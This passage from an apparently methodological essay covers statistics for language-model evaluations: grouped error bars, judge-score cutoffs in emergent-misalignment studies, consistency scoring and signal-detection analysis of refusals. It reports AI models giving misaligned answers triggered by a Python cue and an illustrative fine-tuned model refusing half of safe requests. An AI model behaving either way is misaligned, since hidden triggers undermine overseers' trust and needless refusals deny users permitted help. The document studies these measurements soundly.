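*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that estimates this effect from the data by adding the covariances between results in the same group. The corrected standard error was about three times the usual one for a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 10% larger for another reading test. A developer can get a similar correction by repeatedly resampling whole groups, rather than single responses, and recalculating the mean each time. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this.

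Repeated responses to one prompt also form a group. When Zhou and colleagues treated their 495 attempts per model as independent, the 95% interval for GPT-4.1 was 8.6 percentage points wide. An interval for performance on new problems of the same kind should have been 18.2 points wide, because the test contained only 99 problems. An interval for performance on those 99 problems alone needed to be only 4.1 points wide. A report therefore needs to state whether its interval is for the tested prompts or for others like them.

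For a claim about a training recipe, the groups are the training runs, so a thousand prompts tested on five runs provide only five independent examples of what the recipe does. Standard errors corrected for grouping tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50 groups and warns that with 11 to 20, tests designed for a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8–12%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025), the usual error bars also failed in small tests with grouped questions.

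### Splits created by the measurement

A cutoff on a judge's score can create a split, as in the earlier example of scores that fell from 35 to 25. Studies of emergent misalignment usually use an alignment cutoff of 30 and also require a coherence score above 50. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that the coherence requirement excludes gibberish, which could otherwise score low on alignment.

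The measured rate depends heavily on the choice of judge and on whether a score exactly at the cutoff counts. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, varied both while scoring the same responses, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The cutoff rule can matter because judges use few distinct scores, as Nadaf found, so many responses may get exactly the same score. Domingues and colleagues reduce this bunching by averaging all the scores the judge could have given, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the one it wrote.

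Moving the cutoff can change the size of an effect without changing its direction. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) compares 75 models before and after an additional stage of training. The extra training reduced the misalignment rate by an average of 1.6 percentage points with a cutoff of 20 and 6.7 points with a cutoff of 40. The rate fell in more than 96% of runs at every cutoff tested. The training mainly removed responses with scores between 20 and 40, so reporting only the rate at a cutoff of 20 would have missed most of the reduction.

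Excluding responses below the coherence cutoff can even reverse a trend. Suppose weak steering leaves 95 of 100 responses coherent, 43 of them misaligned, while strong steering leaves only 20 coherent, 17 of them misaligned. Misalignment then falls from 43% to 17% of all responses but rises from 45% to 85% of coherent ones. Nadaf measures misalignment as a share of all responses and points out that the fall at high steering strengths could look like a recovery. Domingues and colleagues measure it as a share of coherent responses. Reporting the number of coherent responses beside either rate prevents this confusion.

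Filters can also differ between experiments in the same paper. Dubiński and colleagues normally required a coherence score above 50, but raised the requirement to 99 for prompts with one code template. When they trained models on code or recipes, they also excluded answers that consisted of code or recipes. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that the rates describe different selections of responses.

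Greedy decoding can also create an all-or-nothing split. In Miller's example, the model answers with one of two tokens, and the probability of the correct one is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Greedy decoding triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the probabilities instead range evenly from 1/3 to 1, greedy decoding also raises the average score from 67% to 75%. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to make an evaluation less noisy, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. If the answer is a single token, a developer can use the token's probability as the score instead of sampling.

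The simplest protection against all of these problems is to publish the raw judge score for every response, along with the prompt, the training seed and the sampling temperature. Readers can then draw a histogram, try other cutoffs and see whether a gap between two groups exists in the scores or only in the labels. Separate scores for different kinds of behavior also help. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in how often they were deceptive, abusive or sycophantic.

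### Single-try and consistent success

A pass mark can apply to a series of responses as well as to one. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers sampled six responses to every question and calculated the chance that four responses drawn from the six would all be correct. If c of the six are correct, this chance is

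C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With six correct responses it is 100%, with five it is 33% and with four it is 7%. The score for a family multiplies the chances for its four questions, so it estimates how often 16 responses would all be correct.

| Model | One response is correct | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
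| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The difference between the third and fourth columns shows how often four responses to the same question would include both right and wrong answers. For GPT-6.2 Astra this is 0.4%, so its performance is almost all-or-nothing by question. For GPT-6 Luna it is 24.5%.

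The family scores support this reading. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's responses had an independent 97.8% chance of being correct, all 16 responses in a family would be correct for 70% of families. If the model instead always failed on 2.2% of the questions, each in a different family, this would be true for 91% of families, close to the observed 92.4%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly and half from questions it sometimes answered correctly.

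Close variants of a question did not usually fail together. Among the 12 best models, 61–85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of their four questions. A developer who tests one wording of each question could therefore easily miss a prompt on which the model always fails.

Measuring consistent success also exaggerates differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single responses and 29.4 points behind on families. Both figures are correct. The single-response rate gives the expected number of errors, while the family score is more relevant to an automated process that fails after any error. For an unwanted behavior, the corresponding figure is the chance that none of k responses shows it.

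Kelly and colleagues kept only questions on which at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. They also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's family score by 4.4 points.

### Separating a shifted cutoff from a changed ability

Fine-tuning can make a behavior more common everywhere, or make the model better at distinguishing the prompts that should elicit it. A rate measured only on prompts that should elicit the behavior rises in both cases. Signal-detection analysis separates them by using two rates. The hit rate H is how often the behavior appears where it should, and the false-alarm rate F is how often it appears where it shouldn't. With z as the probit function,

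d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means the model distinguishes the two kinds of prompts better. A lower criterion, c, means it shows the behavior more readily on both. The table gives an invented example using refusals of unsafe and safe requests.

| Model | Refuses unsafe requests | Refuses safe requests | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
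| After, if only the criterion moved | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 |
| After, if the model distinguishes better | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

An evaluation with only unsafe requests would rank the second model first, although it refuses half of the safe requests.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) used this method to study how system prompts affect refusals in 13 models. It tested eight kinds of prompts, such as instructions to answer directly or to refuse harmful requests, each at three levels of detail. More detailed prompts mostly made the models more willing to refuse. The average criterion fell from 0.506 with the vaguest prompts to 0.363 with the most detailed, while d′ changed only from 2.36 to 2.41, which was not a significant difference. These averages correspond to refusing 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones with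 the vaguest prompts, and 80% and 5.8% with the most detailed.

The same calculation can measure how much a behavior depends on a cue. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the Python cue and less than 0.4% of the time without it, so d′ is at least 1.9. A model that was misaligned on 83% of cued prompts and 17% of uncued ones would have about the same d′, so the behavior in GPT-4o depends on the cue at least as strongly, even though it is much rarer.

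These formulas assume that the model's tendency to refuse follows a normal distribution with the same spread for safe and unsafe requests. As with the probit line, we cannot tell from the averages whether individual prompts are all-or-nothing. Gupta and Tanwisuth also counted requests for clarification and offers of safer help as non-refusals, so a model that recognized an unsafe request and responded sensibly could still get a lower d′. An eight-billion-parameter model first judged the responses. In a small check on responses from the three most advanced models, one human rater agreed with the final labels 68.6% of the time. Those three models were also tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the others. The finding about the criterion is more secure than the exact values of d′, since all 13 models refused more readily when prompted to refuse than when prompted to answer.

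### The case for simple averages

There are good reasons to report only an average. It needs just one response per prompt, and for a fixed number of responses, the mean is most precise when each one goes to a new prompt. In Zhou and colleagues' data, even unlimited repeat responses to each prompt would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%. An average is also easy to compare across papers that use the same test. And a researcher who is free to choose among means, shares, cutoffs and tests for two groups can pick whichever makes the result look best.

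A more elaborate summary may not change the conclusion. Schreiber and Goldstein classified 23 fine-tuned models as misaligned or not, once by their mean alignment scores and once by the share of responses below a cutoff, and the two methods agreed on every model. But that comparison tested only whether fine-tuning had an effect, not whether the effect was concentrated in a few prompts. In Cundy's LoRA experiments, for example, two questions accounted for most of the misalignment. The average correctly shows that something changed, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know whether the model is safe on a particular subject.

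A developer can test whether transfer is all-or-nothing by repeating only some of the prompts, which loses little precision. Suppose the budget is 1,000 responses and the rates at which individual prompts produce the behavior are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Sampling 1,000 prompts once each estimates the average rate with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, while sampling 100 prompts ten times each gives 3.2. Using 800 prompts, with 100 sampled three times and the rest once, gives 1.7, and the repeated prompts show whether transfer is all-or-nothing or graded. All three responses would agree on 100% of the repeated prompts if each prompt were all-or-nothing, on 50% if the rates were evenly spread, and on 25% if every prompt had a rate of 50%.

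Sampling each prompt more than once can save money when new prompts are expensive to write and check. Zhou and colleagues calculate that on their benchmark, it does so when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a response.

Reporting the average makes results comparable with other studies, and adding more detail doesn't change that. A report can give the mean under the field's usual cutoffs first, then the spread across prompts and the result of each run.

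Selective reporting is the most serious objection, but a single average does not prevent it, because a researcher can still choose the judge, cutoff, prompts and seed before averaging. Researchers can limit this freedom by writing down the summaries and cutoffs before seeing the results, and they can publish the raw scores so that others can check whether the choices mattered. When they compare many models or domains, they should also correct for all the comparisons they made, as *evalci* does by default, not only those they report.
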